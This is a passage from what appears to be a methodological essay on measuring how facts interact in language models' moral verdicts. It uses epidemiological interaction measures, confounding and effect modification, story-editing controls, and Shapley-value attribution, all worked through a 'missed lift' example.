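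which is zero only if one of the factors has no effect on its own. Suppose that a is 1 and that neither scale shows an interaction. The joint ratio is then b, which means that the first factor has no effect alongside the second either. Two factors that both affect the outcome must therefore interact on at least one of the two scales. As VanderWeele and Knol point out, someone who reports that two exposures interact on some scale has reported only that both have an effect.

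In the missed lift example, the actual ratio of 25 lies between the two expected ratios, 14 and 50. *Interaction in Theory and in Practice* (Whitcomb and Naimi, 2023) includes a chart of this range. When two factors each raise the risk, any joint ratio between the two expected ratios means that the additive interaction is positive and the multiplicative interaction is negative. The smoking and asbestos figures also fall in this range, with expected ratios of 13.7 and 52.6 and an actual ratio of 40.9.

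The proof covers ratios of probabilities but not ratios of odds. If a model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.10 with neither fact, 0.30 with one, 0.70 with the other and 0.90 with both, then both facts matter, but they don't interact in probability or in log-odds because the four values are symmetrical around 0.50. Without this symmetry, effects that add on one scale will not add on the other.

The reason is the shape of the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The missed lift case starts near the bottom, where either fact alone raises the probability only modestly, while both together reach the steep part. A model that only added the two shifts in log-odds would reach 0.58 and show an additive interaction of +0.30. The actual interaction is smaller, at +0.22, so the curve alone can account for the apparent reinforcement.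 Near the top of the curve, the same kind of model would make the facts appear to weaken each other. If the bare case started at 0.50 and each fact multiplied the odds by nine, either fact alone would give 0.90, both would give 0.99, and the additive interaction would be −0.31.

Machine-learning models that predict how long patients will survive show the same effect. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) proves that even if features add up on the logarithm of the hazard (the risk of dying at a given moment), they interact once the result is converted into a hazard or a probability of survival. Psychologists face a harder version of the problem. In an example from *Discourse on measurement*, two experimental treatments have additive effects on the strength of a memory but interact in the probability of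 recalling it. Nobody can observe memory strength directly, so the shape of the curve relating it to recall is uncertain, whereas the corresponding curve for a language model is known exactly.

### Choosing between probability and log-odds

Epidemiologists have argued for both additive and multiplicative measures of interaction, and some of their arguments apply better to language models than others do. Whitcomb and Naimi note that the data can't determine which measure to use, however well a statistical model fits them.

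The case for the additive scale is clearest in public health. In an example from VanderWeele and Knol, a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in patients with one genotype and from 4% to 10% in patients with another. A doctor with 100 doses would cure three extra people in the first group or six in the second. The ratios don't reflect this difference, because the drug multiplies the cure rate by 2.5 in both groups. If the drug raised the second group's cure rate to only 9%, the ratio would be higher in the first group, although treating the second would still cure more people.

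This argument also applies to a model that answers many users. In 1,000 conversations about a missed lift, the promise would produce 80 extra "wrong" answers if the passengers were not stranded and 300 if they were. Someone who wants to know how often the promise changes what users are told needs these differences. But a difference in probability translates into this many extra answers only if the model picks each answer at random according to its probability. If the model always returns the more probable answer, raising the probability of "wrong" from 0.10 to 0.40 changes no answers, while raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 changes all of them.

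Arguments from mechanism are weak in epidemiology because researchers seldom know enough biology to say how two causes should combine. More is known about language models. In its last step, a model computes a score called a *logit* for each token, then converts the logits into probabilities. The difference between the logits of two answers is the log-odds of one against the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to experiments on models' internals, explain that the final logits come from a running sum to which each component adds its output. A component can therefore easily add a fixed amount to the difference between two logits, but not to a probability. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. In the missed lift example, adding 2 to the log-odds would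 raise the probability from 0.02 to 0.13 in the bare case, but from 0.20 to 0.65 in the case with only the stranding.

This makes addition in log-odds a natural starting assumption for components. It is a weaker assumption for considerations, which are not themselves components. The model may combine the promise with the stranding well before the final sum, and a normalisation step also rescales that sum. A small departure from addition may also have nothing to do with morality. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models how examples in a prompt shift a language model's log-odds, with each further example having a smaller effect. If facts in a story have similarly diminishing effects, that alone could produce an interaction like −0.31.

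Probability and log-odds differ most when the probability is near 0 or 1. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of how a model suppresses an answer it has been told to avoid, considers a change from 99% to 99.9999%. The log-odds rise from 4.6 to 13.8, which requires a large change inside the model, but the probability rises by less than one percentage point, which a user would hardly notice. Log-odds are therefore closer than probabilities to the model's computation, but further from its behaviour.

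Multiplicative measures are popular in large part because they are convenient. Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, produces odds ratios automatically. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals, of which 61% examined interaction or effect modification but only one reported an additive measure. Convenience matters little when comparing four versions of one story, since every measure takes a line of arithmetic. If researchers have to estimate the probabilities by running the model repeatedly, the probability scale is actually more convenient. When none of ten runs produces "wrong", the estimated probability is zero, which is crude but usable, while the estimated log-odds are minus infinity.

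A better argument for multiplicative measures is that they may vary less from one setting to another. In one survey of 125 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, the risk difference varied significantly between studies in 47% and the odds ratio in 35%. VanderWeele and Knol caution that the gap may only reflect how easily each test detects variation. With a language model, one can directly check how much each measure varies. In the missed-lift story, the promise adds 0.08 to the probability without the stranding and 0.30 with it. Its effect on the log-odds is much more stable, at 1.69 without the stranding and 1.39 with it. If the same held across several hundred stories, log-odds would give the simpler description of how the model treats promises.

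VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both kinds of interaction, preferably with the original risks. Heimersheim and Nanda also advise computing several measures, although they trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree. For a moral verdict, publishing all four probabilities takes no extra work and lets readers use whichever scale suits their question.

A single attribution score does not allow this, because someone has to choose the scale before computing it. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, studied simple statistical models in which the features add up in log-odds or on a similar scale. They computed Shapley values for three versions of the output: the underlying score, the probability and the yes-or-no decision. The choice of version sometimes changed which feature mattered most, and even whether a feature appeared to push the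 result up or down.

### Interactions that rescaling can remove

Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction *removable* if some order-preserving rescaling of the outcome makes the effects add up. The interaction in the missed lift is removable. If we relabel the probabilities 0.02, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50 as 0, 1, 2 and 3, the promise adds 1, the stranding adds 2, and together they add 3. Such a rescaling exists for any two facts that each push the verdict in a constant direction, whether or not the other is present.

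A scale invented for one table explains nothing, and Berrington de González and Cox warn against removing an interaction by adopting a scale that nobody can interpret. Cube roots, for example, might make sense for volumes but would be hard to justify for most other quantities. A change of scale is more informative if one familiar scale removes interactions from many tables. Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, using 32 traits recorded in UK Biobank, a large database of British volunteers. They found 188 statistically significant interactions between sex and scores that summarise many genetic variants. Taking the logarithm of the trait eliminated 23.4% of them, and 46.3% disappeared under at least one of the power transformations tried, including the logarithm.

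Height was one of the traits whose interaction disappeared. A genetic variant that makes people 1% taller adds more centimetres to men than to women because men are already taller, but the two effects are equal on a logarithmic scale. The interactions for testosterone mostly remained, as one might expect for a hormone whose biology differs between the sexes. One could sort moral interactions the same way by checking which of those found in probability also appear in log-odds.

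No order-preserving rescaling of the outcome can remove a *crossover* interaction, in which a factor raises the outcome in one setting and lowers it in another, because each effect keeps its direction. Berrington de González and Cox describe an example from a British study of one type of hormone replacement therapy. Among women of normal weight, those who had used the therapy had 1.54 times the risk of endometrial cancer of those who had not, while among obese women they had 0.67 times the risk. Keeling's two-switch bomb has the same structure.

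Rescaling also can't remove an interaction in which a factor has no effect in one setting, because equal numbers stay equal on any scale. VanderWeele and Knol call this a pure interaction and mention genetic variants that seem to affect lung cancer only in smokers. Dancy's enablers and disablers produce this pattern if they switch a reason completely on or off, as the receptive audience did for the funny remark.

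Intensifiers and attenuators, by contrast, only make a reason stronger or weaker, so claims about them have to specify a scale. The stranding intensifies the promise in probability but slightly weakens it in log-odds. A claim that a reason has been switched off also needs checking in log-odds, because an effect can be invisible in probability when the probability is close to 0 or 1.

An interaction that a change of scale can remove is not always an artefact. Berrington de González and Cox point out that crossovers are relatively rare, and that researchers who accepted only crossovers would overlook important findings. The difference between 80 and 300 changed answers affects users even if it disappears on another scale. Tests that don't look for a crossover can also be useful. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a departure from addition in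 models' moral judgments that persisted when they allowed for a curved scale.

### Verdicts that need both facts

The measures so far compare averages or probabilities. Another question is whether there are individuals who would get the disease if exposed to both factors, but not if exposed to only one. If there are, VanderWeele and Knol call this a *sufficient-cause interaction*, after Kenneth Rothman's account of causation, in which a disease occurs when all the causes in a sufficient set are present.

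To ask the same question about a model, suppose that a researcher writes 1,000 different stories about missed lifts, each in four versions, and the model gives every version a yes-or-no verdict. Reading the earlier probabilities as shares of stories, the model judges 20 of the bare versions wrong, 100 with only the promise, 200 with only the stranding and 500 with both. Of these 500 stories, at most 100 are also wrong with the promise alone, and at most 200 are also wrong with the stranding alone. That leaves at least 200 stories that the model judges wrong with both facts but not with either fact alone:

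p11 − p10 − p01 = 0.50 − 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.20

Up to 20 of these stories might also be wrong in the bare version, so at least 180 are wrong *only* when both facts hold. VanderWeele and Knol call this stricter condition an epistatic interaction.

The lower bound rises if we assume that neither fact ever turns a "wrong" verdict into "not wrong". The 20 stories that are wrong in the bare version are then wrong in every version, so they are counted in both the 100 and the 200. At most 280 stories are therefore wrong with at least one of the facts alone, and at least 220 are wrong only with both. This 220 is the interaction contrast, which is why some epidemiologists regard the additive scale as closer to the mechanism. Without that assumption, a positive contrast is not enough, and RERI has to be above 1 to establish a sufficient-cause interaction and above 2 to establish an epistatic one. In the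 missed lift example, RERI is 11, which is above both thresholds.

These results show which facts a verdict needs, but little about how the model reaches it. VanderWeele and Knol describe a disease that develops in two independent stages. One exposure raises the probability of the first stage from 1% to 2%, and the other raises the probability of the second stage from 1% to 5%. The overall risk is 0.01% with neither exposure, 0.02% or 0.05% with one, and 0.10% with both. These figures pass even the stricter test, although neither exposure changes how the other acts. A model could work similarly, with one process assessing whether the driver was answerable and another assessing how bad the outcome was. If a "wrong" verdict required both answerability and a bad enough outcome, many stories would need both facts to receive that verdict, even though the promise affected only the first process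 and the stranding only the second.

Epidemiologists rely on bounds because each patient has only one history, so nobody can observe whether a smoker who worked with asbestos would have developed cancer without it. A model, however, can judge all four versions of a story, each in a fresh conversation so that one verdict does not influence the next. If we assume nothing about the direction of the effects, the shares above allow anywhere from 200 to 500 stories to be judged wrong with both facts but not with either one alone. The researcher can count these stories directly, and can also count how often adding a fact changes the verdict from "wrong" to "not wrong", which epidemiologists have to assume never happens.

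The count is straightforward only if the model always gives the same verdict on the same text. If a story has a 0.50 probability of "wrong", the model gives that answer in about half of repeated runs, and there is no natural way to pair a run of one version with a run of another. The researcher can instead record the more probable answer for each version, but the count then depends partly on the 0.50 threshold.

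## Effect modification and confounding

The four probabilities in the missed-lift table come from versions of one story, each edited by a researcher. Other moral cases come from forums, court records or chat logs, where the presence of a promise seldom varies without other facts varying too. People tend to promise lifts to passengers who have no other way home, so comparing stories with and without a promise partly measures the effect of being stranded. Epidemiologists call this *confounding* and distinguish it from *effect modification*, in which the effect of one factor really differs between groups.

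### One intervention or two

An *intervention* sets a fact to a chosen value, whatever it would otherwise have been. Intervening on a moral prompt means editing its story. *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification* (VanderWeele, 2009) defines effect modification in terms of one intervention and interaction in terms of two.

Suppose a researcher edits a promise into and out of each story in a collection, leaving everything else unchanged. Let V₁ be the verdict with the promise and V₀ the verdict without it. Stranding modifies the effect of the promise if the average of V₁ − V₀ differs between the stories in which the passenger happens to be stranded and those in which she is not. To test for interaction, the researcher also edits the stranding into and out of every story. With a second subscript for the stranding, the two facts interact if the average of V₁₁ − V₀₁ over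 all the stories differs from the average of V₁₀ − V₀₀.

These definitions can give different answers. In VanderWeele's example, a drug for high blood pressure works better in people with a certain gene, and people with the gene tend to have a certain hair colour. Hair colour then modifies the drug's effect, although dyeing someone's hair would not change how well the drug works. Similarly, if stories about missed lifts mention rain mostly when the passenger is stranded, the promise will have a larger effect on the verdict in those with rain, even if adding rain to a story never affects the verdict.

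Interaction can also occur without effect modification. In VanderWeele's hypothetical example, a weight-loss drug takes off 12 units of weight if researchers make children exercise and 7 if they prevent it. But the drug takes off 10 units both in children who exercise by choice and in those who do not, because the active children also eat more sugar, which weakens the drug and exactly cancels the boost from exercise. Exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but partial cancellation could easily hide much of an interaction.

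Which definition matters depends on what someone plans to do. Knol and VanderWeele (2012), in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction*, imagine a housing programme for homeless people that works better for those with jobs, but only because people with jobs tend to have better mental health. The programme's managers could still use employment to decide whom to house first, but they could not expect the programme to work better if they found jobs for everyone. To claim that finding people jobs would improve the programme's effect, researchers would need to account for the confounders of employment as well as those of housing.

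The definitions coincide if nothing else that affects the outcome varies with the second factor. A researcher who edits both the promise and the stranding in an otherwise fixed story can therefore interpret the difference between 0.08 and 0.30 under either definition. If the researcher edits only the promise and then sorts the stories by whether the passenger is stranded, the difference is evidence only of effect modification.

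### The promise in found stories

Now suppose a researcher collects 1,000 stories about missed lifts without editing them. The passenger is stranded in half of the stories. The driver had promised the lift in 80% of the stories where the passenger is stranded and in 20% of the rest. If the model gives each story the matching probability from the missed-lift table, the results are as follows.

| | With a promise | Without a promise | Difference |
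|---|---|---|---|
| Stranded | 0.50 (400 stories) | 0.20 (100 stories) | 0.30 |
| Not stranded | 0.10 (100 stories) | 0.02 (400 stories) | 0.08 |
| All stories | 0.42 (500 stories) | 0.056 (500 stories) | 0.364 |

The bottom row comes from averaging each column:

(400 × 0.50 + 100 × 0.10) / 500 = 0.42

(100 × 0.20 + 400 × 0.02) / 500 = 0.056

The crude effect of a promise, 0.364, is larger than its effect in either group (0.30 and 0.08), so it cannot be an average of the two. The excess comes from the stranding, which occurs in 80% of the stories with a promise and only 20% of those without.

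*Standardising* removes this bias by giving both columns the same mix of stories. With equal numbers of stranded and other passengers, the average is 0.30 with a promise and 0.11 without, a difference of 0.19. The remaining 0.174 of the crude effect is due to confounding.

Standardising does not change the gap between 0.08 and 0.30, which is effect modification, not an error. The European Food Safety Authority's (EFSA) *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* calls effect modification and confounding "entirely different". *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, advises reporting an effect separately for each level of the modifier instead of only adjusting for it. Publishing only the 0.19 would hide that the model responds almost four times as strongly to a promise when the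 passenger is stranded.

The average still depends on the mix of stories. Removing the promise from the 500 stories that contain one would lower the probability of "wrong" by 0.256 on average, because most of those passengers are stranded. Adding a promise to the other 500 would raise it by 0.124 on average. None of these averages, including the 0.19, is confounded.

One factor can be both a confounder and a modifier, as the stranding is here. *Methodological issues of confounding in analytical epidemiologic studies* gives an example in which smokers have four times the heart disease risk of non-smokers. The risk ratio is 1.03 among people on a certain diet and 1.86 among everyone else. The crude ratio of four is higher than both because 90% of the smokers are on the diet, compared with 10% of the non-smokers, and the disease is much more common among people on it.

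A crude effect outside the range of the group effects is a useful warning of confounding for differences and ratios of probabilities, but not for odds ratios. Knol and VanderWeele warn that odds ratios can change when groups are combined, even without confounding. In the standardised stories, the probabilities of 0.30 and 0.11 differ by 1.24 in log-odds, which is less than the 1.39 the promise adds for stranded passengers and the 1.69 it adds for the others. Researchers should therefore not compare a log-odds effect calculated from pooled probabilities with the effects within groups.

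Confounding can also reverse an effect. If the driver had promised the lift in 10% of the stories with a stranded passenger and 90% of the others, the average probability of "wrong" would be 0.14 with a promise and 0.182 without. Promises would seem to lower the probability of "wrong", although they raise it in both groups of stories. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

When we measure how the model responds to the stated promise, the stranding is a confounder even if the promise caused it. The model reads a finished story, and deleting the promise from the text leaves the sentence about the stranding in place, so we have to hold that sentence fixed. Adjusting for the stranding would be a mistake if we were judging how much harm broken promises do, because a passenger with a promise makes no other plans and so is more likely to be stranded when the driver stays at home.

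### How an edit can change more than one fact

Editing stories breaks the link between promises and strandings in the collection, but it may introduce new confounders. Adding a sentence about a promise makes the story longer and may make it sound reproachful. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added vivid descriptions of suffering, such as "terrified screams", to moral dilemmas. Most of the 22 models they tested became more likely to break a moral rule to end the suffering. The descriptions made the language more emotive and also implied worse suffering than the original text did, so either change could explain the result.

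Inferred facts are harder to notice because they appear nowhere in the text. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) asked 3,080 Americans about a country developing nuclear weapons, which was described either as a democracy or as not a democracy. Respondents who read "democracy" also tended to think that the country was richer, more Christian and more likely to be an American ally. The two groups differed in their beliefs about all ten background facts that the researchers checked. Two versions of a story are *information equivalent* if readers' beliefs differ about the fact under study but not about the background. These versions were not, so a difference in support for attacking the country could not show the effect of democracy alone.

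Language models make similar inferences. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o-mini to act as a shopper and varied the prices of 40 groceries. When they asked what the shopper had paid last time, the answers rose with the current price, as they would in real shops but should not in an experiment. Simulated demand also rose implausibly with the price before it fell, whereas demand in a survey of about 1,000 people only fell.

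The same thing could happen in the missed lift example if the prompt did not say how the passenger got home. Suppose the model assigned an 80% probability to her being stranded if there was a promise and 20% if there was not, and averaged its verdict over these possibilities. Adding the promise would then raise the probability of "wrong" from 0.056 to 0.42. The edited prompts would exactly reproduce the crude effect from the found stories, even though the researcher had changed only one sentence.

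### Making edits cleaner

Using a *minimal pair*, two texts that differ as little as possible apart from the fact under study, is not enough to solve this problem, because even a small change in wording can still prompt inferences about other facts. For example, "a democracy" and "not a democracy" differ by only one word but can suggest different background facts about a country. Each text should therefore state the relevant background explicitly. Every version of the missed lift should say whether the passenger got home easily, including the versions in which she did.

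In the experiment by Dafoe and colleagues, stating background facts reduced differences in belief about those facts and closely related ones, but not about others. Asking respondents to think about the situation in the abstract did little. Gui and Toubia found that stated details could also become too prominent. When they specified the price of a competing product, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more.

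Dafoe and colleagues had more success with a story in which chance decided the fact under study. A gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy, who either survived or died, and the army took over if the president died. Readers then had less reason to link the type of government to the country's wealth or religion. Gui and Toubia got a similar benefit by telling the models that the price had been drawn at random. This reduced the error in predicting shoppers' choices for every model they tested, by 1% to more than 60%.

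Chance could decide the stranding, if a neighbour happens to drive past in one version and not in the other. Chance is harder to use for the promise. The driver might type "I'll be there at eight", with the message going through in one version and failing in the other. His intentions are then the same in both, but in the version without a promise he thinks he has made one, which may affect how wrong it is to stay at home. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that such devices can change the thing a researcher wants to study.

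Researchers who need thousands of edited stories usually have a language model rewrite them, but the rewriting has side effects. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score language models' answers during training. When they asked GPT-4o to change only the sentiment of a text, it nearly always corrected typing errors too. Comparing the original with the rewrite would therefore include the effect of better spelling. To avoid this, they rewrite the text a second time to restore the original sentiment, and compare the two rewrites, which both have good spelling.

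This method assumes that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score without interacting with anything else in the text. Promises could violate the first assumption, because adding one tends to lengthen a story and removing one tends to shorten it. The second assumption fails if better prose makes broken promises seem worse. The method then measures the effect of promises in stories tidied by rewriting, not in the original ones. This second assumption is a version of the additive assumption that Kagan criticised.

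Using several wordings of the same fact helps average out the quirks of any single phrase, but it does not remove the effect of an inference that the model could draw from all of them. Control edits, which change the text but not its moral content, show how large an effect must be to be meaningful. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) made such edits, such as changing the weather, to 2,939 personal dilemmas from Reddit. The edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts of four models from 2024 and 2025. Repeating the same prompt gave inconsistent verdicts for 4% to 13% of dilemmas, depending on the model, so most of the changes were probably noise.

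Changing who told the story, or removing the forum's style of speech, altered 24.3% of verdicts. Two readers checked a sample of 100 dilemmas covering all kinds of edits and agreed that every one kept its central conflict. But it is debatable whether changing the narrator is morally neutral, because people who describe their own quarrels tend to leave things out, and a judge might reasonably trust a first-person account less than a third-person one.

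A control should also match the edit in length and position. Shaw and colleagues included neutral passages for this purpose. In clear-cut cases, unpleasant passages made Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B model about 30 percentage points less likely to choose the morally better action than no passage did. Compared with neutral passages, the reduction was at most 9 points in any model. Most of the apparent effect of unpleasantness on Llama-3.2-3B therefore came from putting any extra text before the case.

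A model whose output depends little on what the text means could pass all of these controls, so it also needs the reverse test, in which changing a few words greatly changes the moral content. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, using 30 short scenarios that people and models rated from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). People rated cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" at −2.94 and "to shave him" at 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini rated them at −3.90 and −3.82. Across all the scenarios, the average change in rating was 2.20 points for people and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini. Some of the altered scenarios were strange, such as one about closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, and the models are now old. Still, in a test that used only paraphrases, GPT-4o-mini's stable ratings would have looked like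 a strength.

### Which fact is the reason?

Even a perfectly clean experiment leaves open which of two interacting facts is the reason and which is the moral modifier. The additive interaction is the same number whether one asks how the stranding changes the effect of the promise or how the promise changes the effect of the stranding:

(0.50 − 0.20) − (0.10 − 0.02) = 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22

(0.50 − 0.10) − (0.20 − 0.02) = 0.40 − 0.18 = 0.22

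Ratios behave the same way, as VanderWeele and Knol show. The promise multiplies the probability by 5 without the stranding and by 2.5 with it. The stranding multiplies it by 10 without the promise and by 5 with it, so the ratio halves in both cases.

Effect modification doesn't break the tie, because it treats the two facts differently only according to which one the researcher chose to edit. Someone who edited the stranding and sorted the stories by promise would report the promise as the modifier.

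Further cases can provide better evidence of whether a model treats a consideration as a disabler or as a reason. Dancy would class the passenger's phone call to cancel the lift as a disabler. If the call disables the promise, it should remove the promise's effect and leave the effects of other reasons unchanged. To test this, a researcher could write a version in which the driver made no promise but sent the passenger an insulting message. If the call lowers the log-odds of "wrong" just as much in that version, the model probably treats it as a general ground for leniency, so the call looks more like a reason on the driver's side.

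Another test pairs a suspected modifier with reasons that point in opposite directions. Acting on purpose should make a harmful act seem worse and a helpful one seem better, whereas a reason against an act would normally make both seem worse. This test is less useful for the stranding. A model may well praise a driver more for turning up if the passenger would otherwise have been stranded, but preventing harm is itself a reason for praise.

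In the missed lift example, each fact raises the probability of "wrong" on its own, so neither merely enables the other. The stranding could still modify a reason already present in the bare case, such as the discourtesy of not turning up. To test this, the researcher would have to remove that reason too, for example by having the driver apologise and cancel a day in advance.

The distinction is easy to draw when someone has written it into the system. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) describes a firefighting robot that must choose between saving a patient and saving a supply of insulin. The robot combines the scores of several moral theories. When computing time is short, it can't reliably predict distant consequences, so it gives the utilitarian score less weight. The shortage is a modifier because it enters the formula only as a weight. Nobody has labelled which facts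 serve as weights in a language model, so evidence about its internal components would have to show that one fact changes how the model responds to the other.

### The user's identity and language

Some features of a prompt are not part of the case. A user asking about the missed lift may write in Spanish or mention being a retired nurse. Neither fact counts for or against the driver, so it would be odd to attribute part of the verdict to it, as one would to the promise. It is more useful to treat identity and language as potential effect modifiers and ask whether the promise has the same effect for every user. Identity and language become considerations only if they bear on the case, for example if the user is the driver's employer and the driver was on duty.

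A researcher can answer that question with only one intervention, editing the promise in and out of prompts from each group of users. But any difference between the groups may not be due to language itself. People who write in Spanish may describe different situations, which would make Spanish a proxy, like hair colour in the drug trial. To find out whether language makes the difference, the researcher also has to translate the same stories.

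Translation also creates a problem of information equivalence, because a model may assume that someone who writes in Spanish lives in Spain or Latin America. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) recommends that one such study present each identity in each language to separate the effects of language and identity. Names are a particularly poor way to vary identity. Dafoe and colleagues discuss an experiment in which an applicant for welfare was called either Emily or Latoya. A difference in support could come from hostility to Black applicants or from assumptions about how hard the applicant works.

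The choice of scale matters here too. Suppose that using Spanish instead of English adds 1 to the log-odds of "wrong" in every version of the story. For a passenger who is not stranded, the promise would then raise the probability of "wrong" by 0.18 in Spanish and by 0.08 in English. The promise would seem to matter more than twice as much in Spanish, although it adds 1.69 to the log-odds in both languages.

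## Shapley values

In the missed-lift story, the promise raises the probability of "wrong" by 0.08 without the stranding and by 0.30 with it. The promise's *Shapley value* is the average of these two increases, 0.19. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised this kind of average in 1953 to divide what a group achieves among its members. To explain a machine-learning model, researchers treat the features of the input as the members and the model's output as the achievement.

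### Averaging over orders

We can build the full story from the bare one by adding one fact at a time, and credit each fact with the change in the verdict when we add it. A fact's credit then depends on the order in which we add the facts.

| Order | Credit to the promise | Credit to the stranding |
|---|---|---|
| Promise first | 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 |
| Stranding first | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18 |
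| Average | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The facts' shares add up to the full rise of 0.48 in every order, so their averages do too, unlike the shares found by only adding facts or only removing them.

With n facts there are n! orders, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Write v(C) for the verdict on the version of the story that contains only the facts in the set C. The Shapley value of fact i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C and i) − v(C) ]

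The sum runs over every set C that leaves out i, and |C| is the number of facts in C. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in C come before i, and the second is what i adds to C. With three facts, the weights are 1/3 for adding i to the bare case, 1/6 for adding it to each of the two one-fact cases, and 1/3 for adding it to both other facts together. Ten facts have about 3.6 million orders, but these involve only 1,024 different versions of the story, so 1,024 verdicts are enough to compute the values exactly.

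In log-odds, the same calculation gives 1.54 to the promise and 2.35 to the stranding, which add up to the rise of 3.89. On either scale, each figure is the fact's separate effect plus half the interaction:

| | Promise | Stranding |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.08 + 0.22/2 = 0.19 | 0.18 + 0.22/2 = 0.29 |
| Log-odds | 1.69 − 0.31/2 = 1.54 | 2.51 − 0.31/2 = 2.35 |

The two facts reinforce each other in probability and dampen each other in log-odds. Someone who saw only the Shapley values would miss this difference, because the promise happens to get about 40% of the total on both scales.

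### What justifies equal halves?

The usual justification is that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions, known as axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the difference between the full case and the baseline.
- *Symmetry*: two facts that make the same difference to every combination of the other facts get the same share.
- *Dummy*: a fact that never changes the verdict, as the day of the week should not, gets zero.
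- *Additivity*: if one table of verdicts is the sum of two others, its shares are the sums of theirs.

The proof works by splitting the table of verdicts into simpler ones. After subtracting the baseline of 0.02, the missed lift splits like this:

| | Neither | Promise only | Stranded only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise part | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Stranding part | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
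| Joint part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Sum | 0 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.48 |

In the promise part, the stranding is a dummy, so the promise gets the whole 0.08. Likewise, the stranding gets the whole 0.18 of its own part. In the joint part, neither fact has any effect without the other, so symmetry and efficiency together give each fact 0.11. By additivity, each fact's Shapley value is the sum of its shares. A table with any number of facts splits into parts this way, and the joint part of k facts always divides into k equal shares.

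Splitting the joint part equally therefore depends on two axioms. Symmetry makes the two shares equal, and additivity allows us to consider the joint part by itself. Without additivity, other rules would also satisfy the remaining three axioms for the missed lift. For example, one could divide the whole 0.48 in proportion to the separate effects of 0.08 and 0.18, which would give 0.15 to the promise and 0.33 to the stranding.

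Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the sum of two games has no particular meaning, and they cite a game theory textbook that calls additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two". For language models, the sum sometimes does have a meaning. A researcher who asks for a verdict with the answer options in both orders and averages the results would want the attributions to average too, which additivity guarantees and the proportional rule doesn't. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) defend the axiom similarly in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, as a way to preserve whatever linear structure a model has. This is a reason to want attributions that add up consistently, but it doesn't show that a promise deserves half the credit for the effect it has together with a stranding.

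A different objection to symmetry is that it rules out any information that is not in the table. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops the axiom and averages over only some of the orders, such as those that put causes before their effects. If the promise always comes first, it gets 0.08 and the stranding gets 0.40, because the later fact takes the whole interaction. This order suits the view that the harm is what counts. The reverse order gives 0.30 to the promise and 0.18 to the stranding, which suits the view that the breach is what counts. Splitting the interaction equally is a compromise that neither side need accept. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, criticise fixed orders because a cause that always comes first can never receive a share of what it achieves jointly with its effects.

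There is also a reading of the 0.19 that needs no axioms. VanderWeele and Knol show that when two factors vary independently, the average effect of one of them is its separate effect plus the interaction times the proportion of cases in which the other is present. For the promise, this is

0.08 + 0.22 × (proportion of passengers stranded)

which equals 0.19 if half of the passengers are stranded. So for two facts, splitting the interaction equally amounts to averaging over a collection of stories in which the other fact is present half the time. That may be a poor description of the stories people actually bring to a model. With more than two facts, assuming that each of the others is independently present half the time yields a close relative of the Shapley value, the *Banzhaf value*, which gives all combinations of the other facts equal weight.

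### Three test models

Attributions for real moral verdicts are hard to check because nobody knows the right ones in advance. Invented models whose workings are obvious make it easier to see what Shapley values leave out. In the following table, the two facts always have the same effect, so they share a column, and the baseline is the case with neither fact.

| Model | Neither | Either one alone | Both | Shapley value of each | Separate effect of each | Interaction |
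|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0 | +0.90 |
| Either suffices | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.90 | −0.90 |
| Exactly one | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.90 | −1.80 |

The "both needed" and "either suffices" models get identical scores, although they disagree about every case that contains only one of the facts. These are the two patterns in Keeling's dilemma for additive reasons. In a third model that adds the facts, with a probability of 0.50 for one of them alone, each fact would also score 0.45. So if a model condemns a driver, a score of 0.45 for the promise doesn't show whether removing the promise would have changed the verdict completely, partly or not at all.

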